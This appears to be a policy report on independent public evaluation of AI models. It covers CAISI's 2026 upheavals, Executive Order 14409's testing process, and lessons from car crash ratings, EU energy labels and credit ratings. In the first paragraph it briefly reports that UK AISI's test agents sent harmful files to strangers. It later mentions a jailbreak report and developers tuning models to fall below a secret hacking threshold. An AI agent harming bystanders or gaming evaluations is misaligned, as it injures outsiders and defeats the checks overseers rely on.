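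A safe harbour law would probably help universities and a rater's contractors more than the agency itself, which is harder to intimidate. It would need conditions, because few legislators would want to excuse a tester for everything done in good faith after UK AISI's test agents sent harmful files to strangers. The law also wouldn't by itself oblige a developer to hand over anything, so a tester protected from lawsuits could still have no way to test a closed model without its safeguards.

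### Conflict-of-interest rules and publication

Federal law already bars American officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. Ethics rules also generally keep new employees away from specific matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency makes an exception. Someone who recently left Anthropic would therefore not normally grade an Anthropic model. Someone who still owns Anthropic shares should stay away from OpenAI's models as well, because a poor grade for a competitor could make those shares more valuable. In a team of about 30, excluding a few such people could leave a test short of staff.

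The rules are looser for people who leave. Former officials may not represent a new employer before the government on specific matters they worked on, but they can usually take the job. A rater could make its testers wait a year before joining a company they had graded, and pay them during that year. The programme costed earlier has 19 engineers, statisticians and security staff. If three of them left for developers each year, paying them to wait would cost about $750,000, or less than 4% of the budget. An unpaid wait would be cheaper, but it would put off recruits who are already accepting lower salaries.

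Blind marking costs even less. If caseworkers don't know which model wrote the letters they mark, their past employers hardly matter. The engineers who set up each model will still know which one it is, so the evaluator would need recusal rules for them.

The rater should settle the terms of publication before it tests anything. It could give each company ten working days to point out factual errors, then publish with or without the company's consent and print any reply beside the grade. It could also list every test it starts, so that nobody can quietly drop a bad result, and mark a model "access refused" if the developer pulls out. It could withhold details that would help an attacker. A developer might refuse these terms for a pre-release model, but the rater could then buy access on launch day and publish a few weeks later.

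### Compulsory testing

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make access mandatory. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a testing programme in the Department of Energy for any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have to provide code, training data and model weights on request, which is much more access than NIST has announced under CAISI's agreements. A company that released a covered model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations.

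Congress has not required such testing. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* at the end of September 2026 that the United States would keep to self-regulation. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had just signed a pact with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

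Even if the bill passed, it would do little to help an office choose software, because its tests concern dangers such as loss of control and attacks on infrastructure. Some powerful models could also fall below its computing threshold, since, as Biometric Update points out, better algorithms can make a model much more capable without a matching increase in computing. Developers would keep some influence because they would know more about their models than the testers did. A reluctant company could hand over the weights and offer no help in running them.

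For office tasks, the government could instead refuse to buy a model unless the developer let the rater test the version on sale and publish the result. Developers that sell nothing to the government could ignore this condition, but the rater could still test their models through ordinary accounts.

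## Can the evaluator stay independent of the government that runs it?

A public evaluator can avoid depending on AI companies by paying for its own access to their models. But politicians can still replace its director, hold back its reports or ignore its findings, and in 2026 the Trump administration did all three to CAISI.

### CAISI's year

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but he lasted four days. Transformer reports that the White House intervened, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports the Commerce Department's explanation that it picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, while Burns was still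 going through onboarding.

Dropping Burns went much further than the usual one-year recusal from a former employer's models. Other researchers could reasonably conclude that they might lose the job because of a past employer's dispute with the government.

Control was also moving towards the White House. At about the same time, according to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

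On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a new process for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. The Journal linked the pause to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to continue its tests and share the results inside the government.

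Fall resigned in July, after about three months. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* says the department gave no reason, although an official said the appointment was "always intended to be temporary". Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only at the end of June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but had not done so by November.

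In October, Reuters described the plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Much of this account comes from anonymous sources, and the government has not published the instructions.

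### What CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI has continued to publish some research since the June pause, although the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, said it had stopped. NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models released since then, as well as the October guidance on incidents and the November draft on measuring uplift. The pause applied to reports on models, so it did not necessarily affect general guidance.

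Reports on Chinese models resumed within six weeks, which is harder to explain. One possible reason is that the executive order hardly concerns those models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the testing framework that followed the order depends on voluntary cooperation from developers and leaves out open models. Officials may therefore have seen no need to hold back a report on GLM-5.2 while negotiating with American companies.

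These reports are also politically convenient. When CAISI published its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. CAISI's figures can be correct and still please him more than a report on an American model's weaknesses would. The pause probably still applies to separate reports on American models, but CAISI had published none since 2024, so outsiders would see little difference.

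CAISI also dropped a subject that would embarrass China, so political convenience does not explain everything it left out. Its earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking found the model highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, according to NIST. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship, and the Kimi K3 report covers only hacking. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask why. The administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study such censorship and publish its evaluations "as appropriate".

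Reports can also stall even when no one has ordered a halt. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security, a law and policy journal, that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

Selective publication can mislead buyers even if every published figure is correct. Suppose a rater tests 20 office tools and finds five are poor, but officials hold back three of those five reports. Buyers see 17 grades, two of them poor, so about 12% of the tools seem poor when the true figure is 25%. They also can't tell a tool with a suppressed report from an untested one.

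### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
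2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

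The 30-day period in the order ends when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as a wait before general release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 May, the government could start testing at the beginning of April, and the public might not get the model until June. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

The order gives NIST a smaller role than its experience would suggest. The agencies designing the process must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the first draft did not mention NIST's director. But the order does not name NIST or the Commerce Department among those the NSA director is to consult when deciding whether a model qualifies. Some officials told The Wall Street Journal that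 the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A legal analysis in Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement without authority from Congress. But the disclaimer covers only that section, so it does not stop the government from restricting a model under another law.

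### How voluntary testing came to resemble licensing

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model to only a small group of partners on 26 June. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release.

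Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that these steps together amount to a de facto licensing system (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, in the legal publication Lawfare). The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the argument in more detail. OpenAI agreed to the government's request, but on this view the request was hard to refuse because the government had recently taken the products of a competitor, Anthropic, off the market.

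"Licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI told the government its plans, limited the launch and waited for approval. One could object that OpenAI was legally free to launch, and that any government might act against a model that is unusually good at hacking. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Two cases in one month are also limited evidence of a permanent system.

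A normal licensing system would at least have public criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the action against Anthropic was arbitrary because it did not rest on formal tests or agreed thresholds. A report from Amazon about a jailbreak apparently prompted the action. Officials seem to have paid little attention to CAISI's own findings on the models, though there is no evidence that anyone altered those findings.

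Critics disagree about whether the government has gone too far or not far enough. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the order provides the basis for a workable system but should have been mandatory. Conner wants Congress to set clear requirements and let courts review any restriction on a model. Both prefer binding law to private requests.

For now, outsiders cannot read the rules of the voluntary system. Conner lists basic questions that remain open, including which models the system covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose its early access to American models. Cairncross's office refused to release key documents about the framework, despite the September agreement to release them, according to The Information.

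This secrecy makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Center for American Progress suggests that an administration could name one political party as a trusted partner and exclude the other, or delay a model while approving one from a company the president's family had invested in. It does not claim that either has happened.

### Advice, purchases and permission

The more that depends on a grade, the more reason people have to interfere with it. Suppose a model earns its developer $12 billion a year. The table shows what a poor grade might cost the developer under three invented sets of rules.

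| What the grade decides | Assumption | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: buyers may consult it | 1% of sales go to competitors | $120 million a year |
| Purchases: federal agencies may not buy a model graded below B | Agencies account for 5% of sales | $600 million a year |
| Permission: nobody may buy the model until it passes | The launch slips by a month | $1 billion a month |

Politicians also have more to gain from a grade that determines whether a company can launch a model. An official who can delay a launch can ask for something in return, but can ask for little in exchange for a better score in a buyer's guide. The James Madison Institute, a free-market policy group, argues that any regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power". "Inevitably" is too strong, because published rules and courts can limit how officials use that power.

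The European Union is testing that approach. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers go far beyond CAISI's, but the Act specifies when the Commission may order an evaluation, and a developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

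The Commission also faces political pressure. Politicians lead it, and it both investigates and punishes companies. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Those cases could show whether it will act against major American companies and whether it explains its decisions well enough for others to check them.

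They could also give CAISI a conflict of interest. According to NIST, one of its official duties is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. If the Commission restricted an OpenAI model as unsafe, CAISI might have to argue against the restriction while also testing the model, which would make it poorly placed to rate the model impartially.

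As little as possible should therefore depend on grades for office tasks. If agencies require only that a model be tested and the result published before they buy it, the rater faces less pressure than it would with a minimum grade, because a developer with a poor result could still make the sale. If agencies need a minimum, they could apply it only to severe errors.

### Closeness to the White House

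The best argument for moving CAISI closer to the president is that it had little influence in June. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the move was needed. Supporters told the Associated Press that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. UK AISI gives their argument some support, because it is influential and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

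Critics who fear that the White House will mute findings have no example, but an informal arrangement makes one hard to find. If an official calls to suggest that a paragraph is unhelpful, the published report will not show that the call took place. The British adviser's two roles are public, so it is easier to ask about conflicts between them.

Officials can hear results early without being able to change them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, sets the dates of its monthly jobs reports well in advance, and the president's economic advisers get the figures shortly before everyone else. CAISI could similarly announce each publication date in advance and send the White House the finished report a day before. An urgent warning about a dangerous model could go sooner, though a grade for a task like drafting benefits letters would rarely need to.

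### What needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. Its tasks might help criminals, and developers could train their models on it. In a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, both praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

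These reasons for secrecy apply less well to the scheme's rules. An examination board keeps next year's questions secret but publishes the syllabus and the appeals process. The government could likewise keep the tasks classified but publish who decides, how long a decision takes and what kinds of hacking count. It might also have to keep the exact threshold secret, because a developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

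An evaluator that rates AI models on office work needs to keep little secret beyond its held-out test cases. A classified grade for drafting letters would be useless to almost every office that wanted one.

### Would a statute help?

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee advanced in June, would write CAISI's role into law and modestly increase its budget. Transformer argues that this would protect the center from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to close. Greater security might also help the center recruit. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

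The Act would probably not have changed the main events of 2026 had it been in force. Giving CAISI a permanent legal role would not by itself have kept Burns in his job, led to a report's release or made anyone listen to CAISI before withdrawing Anthropic's models. Congress would have to add specific protections for each of these. The Act would be more useful against an administration that quietly gave CAISI's staff and duties to someone else while leaving it on the organisation chart.

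The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. It could become a separate agency within the Commerce Department, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to Energy, State or the Pentagon. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with publishing bad news about American products. The pressure on CAISI in 2026 came from the department's leaders and the White House, and both would still have authority over a separate agency within Commerce. NIST does not appear to have caused CAISI's problems that year. A move to the Pentagon would probably mean more classified work, while a public rater needs to work openly.

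Some evidence supports keeping ordinary ratings at NIST. Its AITE measurement programme, which has no part in national security decisions, seems to have carried on normally while CAISI did not. NIST announced AITE on 27 July, about seven weeks after the reported pause, and had published the first scores by August. However, those scores covered only one unnamed model, so officials had little reason to object.

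### Fixed terms

A fixed term would let a director publish an unwelcome report without worrying about reappointment every few months, but only if the president cannot easily end the term early. In August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after a weak jobs report, although her four-year term had more than two years left. Congress could allow dismissal only for misconduct, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

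A term can also protect a bad director. If a president appoints someone who suppresses poor grades for political allies, the next president would have to keep that director. The law could instead require the government to give Congress written reasons for a dismissal within, say, 30 days. This would not have kept Burns in the job, but it would have given the public an official explanation that others could check.

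### A duty to publish

Official promises to publish tend to include a phrase that lets officials decline to. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish work on Chinese censorship "as appropriate", and the executive order uses the same words about sharing assessments with developers and researchers. A useful duty to publish would set a deadline and list the exceptions.

Rules could require the evaluator to publish its results within 60 days of finishing a test, or of the model's launch if that comes later. It could withhold only test questions, personal data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. A named official would have to give a written reason for each omission. After six months, the evaluator would have to publish the withheld material unless an inspector outside its chain of command renewed the omission. Under these rules, the evaluator could not have left the DeepSeek-R1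 results unpublished for months without an explanation.

Officials could still cancel a test instead of suppressing its report. The censorship results may have disappeared because CAISI didn't run those tests on the newer models. The evaluator would therefore need to publish its planned tests at the start of each year and explain any it dropped. CAISI has published reports on only a handful of the models it has tested. Even if it only listed the others, after each one launched, buyers would know which models the government had examined.

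Congress might accept a longer delay for tests of dangerous abilities, because some developers would otherwise refuse to provide early access.

### Separating the standard from the check

Under the executive order, the NSA helps write the secret benchmarks, and its director decides which models cross the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert who could catch a mistake. It recommends that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since the order gives none.

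A second measurement would make mistakes less likely. Suppose the threshold is 50 points, a model's true ability is 48, and one test has a standard error of 3 points. The model has about a 25% chance of scoring above 50 by luck. If an outside center ran an equally precise test with its own questions and the agencies averaged the two results, the chance would fall to about 17%. The chance of missing a model with a true ability of 52 would fall by the same amount.

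The centers do not depend on money from AI developers, and several already have the secure rooms and staff for classified work. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time, which matters when the government has a model for at most 30 days. The proposal offers less protection against political pressure, because the Pentagon pays for these centers and also contains the NSA. A center that depends on the Pentagon for its next contract may hesitate to say that the NSA got a result wrong. Congress could reduce this problem by paying for the assessments separately and having each center send its findings to the relevant committees as well as the agencies.

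The same separation would be simpler for office work. A panel of caseworkers, benefits applicants and agency buyers could decide how serious each kind of error is and set the boundary between an A and a B. The rater would measure the models but could not move that boundary. If a minister wanted a favoured product to get an A, the panel would have to change the published rule for every product.

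## What do car safety stars, energy labels and credit ratings show?

Even if a panel sets a sensible boundary between an A and a B, almost every product may earn an A ten years later. Something like this happened to the safety stars on American cars and the energy labels on European fridges. Credit rating agencies made a more expensive mistake when they gave their top grade to thousands of mortgage securities that they soon had to downgrade. These schemes are all decades old, so researchers have been able to compare the grades with what later happened to drivers, appliance owners and investors.

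| | US car stars | EU energy labels | Credit ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Contractors working for a federal agency | Manufacturers, with spot checks by national authorities | Private agencies, using information from the issuer |
| Who pays | The government | The manufacturer | Usually the issuer, which is selling the bond |
| What the grade should predict | Serious injury in a crash, and the chance of rolling over | Energy use compared with similar products | Whether investors will get their money back |
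| What went wrong | Almost all cars got four or five stars | The top classes filled up, and tests differed from home use | Risky mortgage securities got top grades |
| Main repair | Harder tests for 2011 models, and new pass/fail checks in 2026 | A new A to G scale in 2021 | Public supervision and less legal weight, but issuers still pay |

### How a car gets its stars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety agency, set up its New Car Assessment Program in 1978. Manufacturers must certify that every new car meets minimum safety standards. The program's star ratings show how well a car performs beyond that minimum.

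*Vehicle Safety* (2005), by Congress's auditor, GAO, reports that NHTSA buys base models from ordinary dealers, so that manufacturers can't supply specially prepared cars, and pays contractors to crash them. The agency picks models that it expects to sell well or that have changed, and carries over the ratings of unchanged ones. In the 2004 fiscal year, it ran 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests for $7.7 million, or about $64,000 per test. Its crash ratings covered about 85% of new vehicles sold.

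The program now has four parts, which NHTSA describes on its ratings page:

- **Frontal crash:** the car hits a fixed barrier at 35 mph, which is like a head-on crash with an identical car at the same speed.
- **Side crash:** a moving barrier weighing 3,015 pounds hits the standing car at 38.5 mph.
- **Pole crash:** the car slides sideways into a narrow pole at 20 mph.
- **Rollover:** NHTSA measures how top-heavy the car is and sees whether its wheels lift in a sharp manoeuvre.

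In the crash tests, dummies record the forces on the head, chest and other parts of the body. NHTSA converts these forces into the chance of an injury serious enough to need hospital care. It gives five stars for a chance below 10%, four for 10–15%, three for 15–20%, two for 20–40% and one for anything higher.

The rollover rating depends mainly on a simple ratio:

stability factor = distance between left and right wheels / (2 × height of the centre of gravity)

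A vehicle's static stability factor is half the distance between its left and right wheels, divided by the height of its centre of gravity. A car with wheels 1.6 metres apart and a centre of gravity 0.55 metres high has a factor of 1.45. An SUV with the same distance between its wheels and a centre of gravity 0.70 metres high has a factor of 1.14, so it is more likely to roll over. The rollover rating does not measure how well the vehicle protects people in a rollover.

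NHTSA combines the results into an overall score, with weights based on how many real injuries each kind of crash causes. Under the formula it adopted for 2011 models, the calculation is in effect:

overall risk = (5 × frontal risk + 4 × side risk + 3 × rollover risk) / 12

Suppose an SUV has a frontal risk of 7%, a side risk of 4% and a 20% risk of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash. Its overall risk is 9.25%, which earns five stars despite the rollover risk. NHTSA also publishes the separate ratings, so a careful buyer can spot the weakness. If a test reveals a problem such as a fuel leak, NHTSA adds a warning symbol but leaves the stars unchanged.

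Overall star ratings are comparable only between vehicles of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other, so buyers can easily misread them. A five-star small car is less safe than a five-star pickup if the two collide. GAO cites a 2003 NHTSA study which found that frontal crashes between cars and light trucks or vans killed almost four times as many people in the cars as in the trucks or vans. Some experts told GAO that manufacturers had made large vehicles stiffer to do well in the tests, which may have made them more dangerous to everyone else.

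### Do the stars predict deaths?

People who choose safe cars may also drive more carefully, which would make the stars look more predictive than they are. Harless and Hoffer (2007), in *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, therefore compared versions of the same model with different ratings. Drivers of cars with one to four stars had a much higher risk of dying than drivers of five-star versions.

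The university's announcement, *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007), did not extend this finding to trucks. Hoffer also noted that only a tiny percentage of accidents resemble NHTSA's frontal test. The stars probably predict deaths in other crashes because good belts, airbags and body structures help in many of them.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, runs its own tests. Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, found that drivers of better-rated vehicles generally had a lower risk of dying, though not in every group of vehicles. The advantage was largest in crashes like the test. In head-on crashes between similar vehicles, the driver of the one rated "good" had about 74% lower odds of dying than the driver of the one rated "poor". Across all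 two-vehicle crashes, the difference was 34% and not statistically significant. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* examined a newer IIHS test, in which only a small part of the car's front hits the barrier. It found that a driver's risk of death in a frontal impact was 12% lower in a vehicle rated good than in one rated poor.

European results conflict. Some researchers found a 40% lower risk of fatal injury in five-star cars than in two-star ones, while others looked at 1,259 people in crashes similar to the tests and found no significant link. Overall, the evidence supports using crash ratings to avoid a bad car more than to choose between two good ones. GAO's *Highway Safety* warned in 1995 that two vehicles might not rank in the same order if NHTSA tested them again.

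### Better cars and crowded grades

Crash ratings seem to change how manufacturers build cars. The Nissan Kicks initially got a poor rating in an IIHS test that emphasises protection for people in the back seat. Nissan then changed the rear seat belts, and IIHS (2026) rates cars built after June 2026 as good. NHTSA's checkmarks for driver-assistance features may have had a similar effect. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) reports that about 6% of vehicles had a forward collision warning that met the agency's criteria in 2011, and 92% did in 2023. Some of this increase would have happened anyway as sensors became cheaper.

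Manufacturers sometimes improve only what the test measures. In 2016 IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings for small-overlap frontal crashes on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. IIHS then began rating the passenger's side too.

A weak test can also produce high grades without such tactics. GAO looked at 27 vehicles that IIHS had rated poor for side crashes and found that NHTSA had given 21 of them four or five stars. NHTSA used a lower barrier, closer in height to a car than an SUV, and did not count head injuries in its star ratings. By then, more than 95% of NHTSA's latest crash tests produced four or five stars.

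NHTSA made the tests harder for 2011 models, but the ratings clustered again. Consumer Reports (2022) told the agency that almost all vehicles were getting four or five stars. The National Consumers League called the rating a "mere participation trophy" in *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program*.

NHTSA describes four stars as average risk or better, which puts "average" at a 15% chance of serious injury. Almost every car can be average or better because the average describes an older fleet. NHTSA fixed the 15% figure when it designed the ratings for 2011 models. The agency also won't rank cars within the top grade. When Tesla advertised in 2018 that its Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car NHTSA had tested, the agency replied in a statement that there is no "safest" vehicle among those with five stars.

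### Slow updates and new checkmarks

NHTSA's notice calls the 2011 change the program's last major upgrade. In late 2024 the agency decided to add pedestrian protection and four driver-assistance features, starting with 2026 models. The manufacturers' trade group asked for a delay, partly because NHTSA had not published its pedestrian test procedures. That complaint was reasonable, since a company can't design a car for a test it hasn't seen. The agency postponed the changes by a year. In *Vehicle safety is changing. NHTSA's NCAP should too*, the group's president, Bozzella (2025), then complained, also reasonably, that the ratings were not keeping pace with new technology.

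NHTSA may delay its ratings further. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026) summarises an August proposal to postpone a comparative rating of crash-avoidance technology by one year and new overall ratings by two. NHTSA would also drop the rollover manoeuvre, but buyers would lose little information, since GAO found that it changed a rating by half a star at most. The agency also has fewer people to do the work. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026).

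Another reason NHTSA moves slowly is that it usually publishes a proposal, collects comments and answers them before it changes the ratings. GAO found that IIHS could change a test whenever it chose, and officials of the Australian and European programs said their programs could move faster because governments did not fully control them.

NHTSA grades the new driver-assistance tests as pass or fail rather than with stars. In May 2026, Shepardson reported for Reuters that the Tesla Model Y was the first vehicle to pass all four, which cover automatic braking for pedestrians, lane keeping, blind-spot warning and blind-spot intervention. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*, the result applies only to cars built on or after 12 November 2025. It does not cover Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which NHTSA was investigating separately.

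NHTSA awards these checkmarks when a manufacturer attests that a model passes, so they resemble a supplier's declaration more than the crash stars do. A pass doesn't ensure that drivers understand the feature. GAO's *Driver Assistance Technologies* (2024) cites a survey in which 27% to 79% of consumers, depending on the technology, misunderstood its limits.

The first pedestrian results came out in September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from ten manufacturers met the criteria. The website also marks models as failed, pending or not submitted. Buyers who see "not submitted" know that a result is missing, but not whether the car would have failed.

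### How an A fridge became the worst on sale

When the European Union introduced energy labels for fridges in the mid-1990s, the classes ran from A (best) to G (worst). They depended on an index that compared a fridge's yearly electricity use with a reference value for fridges of similar size. An A required an index below 55. As fridges improved, the EU added A+ and A++ in 2004 and later A+++, which required an index below 22.

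From July 2012 the EU barred manufacturers from putting ordinary new fridges rated below A+ on the market, so A+ looked excellent but was the lowest class they could still supply. In experiments with German consumers choosing televisions, Stefanie Heinzle and Rolf Wüstenhagen found that adding classes above A weakened the label's effect on choices. A buyer who would pay more for an A than a C may not pay more for an A++ than an A+.

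In March 2021 the EU returned to an A to G scale on energy labels for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions, and light bulbs followed in September. An A+++ fridge could become a B, C or D without using more electricity. For four months before the change, manufacturers had to supply both labels with new appliances. The law aims to leave class A empty when a new scale starts. It also requires the European Commission to consider another reset once 30% of products sold reach A, or 50% reach A or B, if it expects further technical progress. This rule is probably the EU's most useful precedent for other raters, because manufacturers know in advance that an A will become harder to earn.

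The index can give a large fridge a better grade than a small one that uses less electricity, and a reset does not fix this. Suppose the reference value is 600 kilowatt-hours a year for a large fridge and 300 for a small one. A large fridge with an index of 30 would have earned an A++ while using 180 kilowatt-hours a year, and a small one with an index of 40 would have earned an A+ while using 120. The label also printed the yearly consumption, which was the better guide to the electricity bill.

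### From the laboratory to the kitchen

Manufacturers test their own products, and national authorities check a small share of them. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2020 that non-compliance was still a significant problem. The Commission estimated that 10–25% of products broke the rules and that this cut the expected energy savings by about a tenth.

A product can also comply and still use more energy at home than in the official test. Under the old method, laboratories tested fridges with the doors closed in a room at 25°C. The warm room was supposed to make up for not opening the doors, but it couldn't represent every kitchen. Dishwasher labels are based on an "eco" programme that many people skip because it takes hours. In 2017 a group of environmental organisations tested televisions, fridges and dishwashers under more realistic conditions, and many used more energy than in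 the official test.

Laboratories tested vacuum cleaners empty for the EU's energy label. The British manufacturer Dyson argued that this favoured machines that lose suction as they fill with dust. In 2018, the EU's General Court agreed that the method did not reflect normal use and struck down the label.

A product might behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. In 2015 the research group ComplianTV found that some Samsung televisions dimmed and saved power during the fast-changing official test clip but not in ordinary viewing. Samsung said the dimming feature also worked at home and was not designed to cheat. EU rules adopted in 2019 forbid manufacturers to design appliances that detect a test and change their performance. They also forbid software updates that increase a product's measured energy use unless the owner agrees first.

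### How risky mortgages became top-rated securities

The three largest credit rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, grade bonds by how likely investors are to get their money back, with AAA as the best grade. Investors originally paid for ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began charging the bonds' issuers instead, partly because photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. The researchers John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie found that while only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers in 1974, S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's.

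Mortgage securities made the conflict worse because a few investment banks brought the agencies a lot of business. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the ones with the most favourable view. This would inflate grades even if the agencies were honest. Suppose a security needs a 20% cushion against losses to deserve an AAA, and three agencies independently estimate the cushion needed, with a standard error of two percentage points. The lowest estimate would average about 18.3%, and the bank could hire the agency that made it. The agencies also let banks see their models, so a bank could adjust a pool of mortgages until it just qualified.

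The models underestimated how many mortgages could fail together. For example, an AAA security might be backed by 100 mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and lose money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 0.08%. But there might instead be a 90% chance of a healthy housing market, in which 7% of borrowers default, and a 10% chance of a slump, in which 37% do. The average default rate would still be 10%, but the chance of a loss would rise to about 10%.

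The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Many of these securities still repaid most or all of what they owed, but the AAA grade was supposed to identify investments that were almost free of risk.

Investors who doubted a rating often couldn't ignore it. American regulators had used ratings since the 1930s to decide which bonds banks could hold, and they later used them to set how much capital financial firms needed and what money market funds could buy. An issuer that paid for a high rating was therefore buying access to these buyers as well as an opinion, so an agency could keep selling ratings that investors no longer trusted.

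### What changed after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. It also created an office at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, to examine the rating agencies every year. Rating agencies have to disclose more about their methods and past performance, and they have to keep sales staff away from the people who set ratings.

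Making the agencies legally responsible for their ratings proved harder. Dodd-Frank exposed them to the same liability as other experts whose opinions appear in the official documents for a bond sale. In July 2010 the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include ratings in those documents. Issuers then could not publicly sell new bonds backed by assets such as car loans, because the rules for those bonds required the documents to include a rating. The Commission suspended the requirement within days and later extended the suspension indefinitely.

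Supervision has made the rating process easier to inspect, but agencies still have a reason to please issuers, who pay for the ratings and usually choose the agency. The Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new security of this kind, but the final law only ordered a study, and the board was never created. The three largest agencies still issue more than nine-tenths of ratings in the United States, and state insurance regulators still use ratings to set how much capital insurers need.

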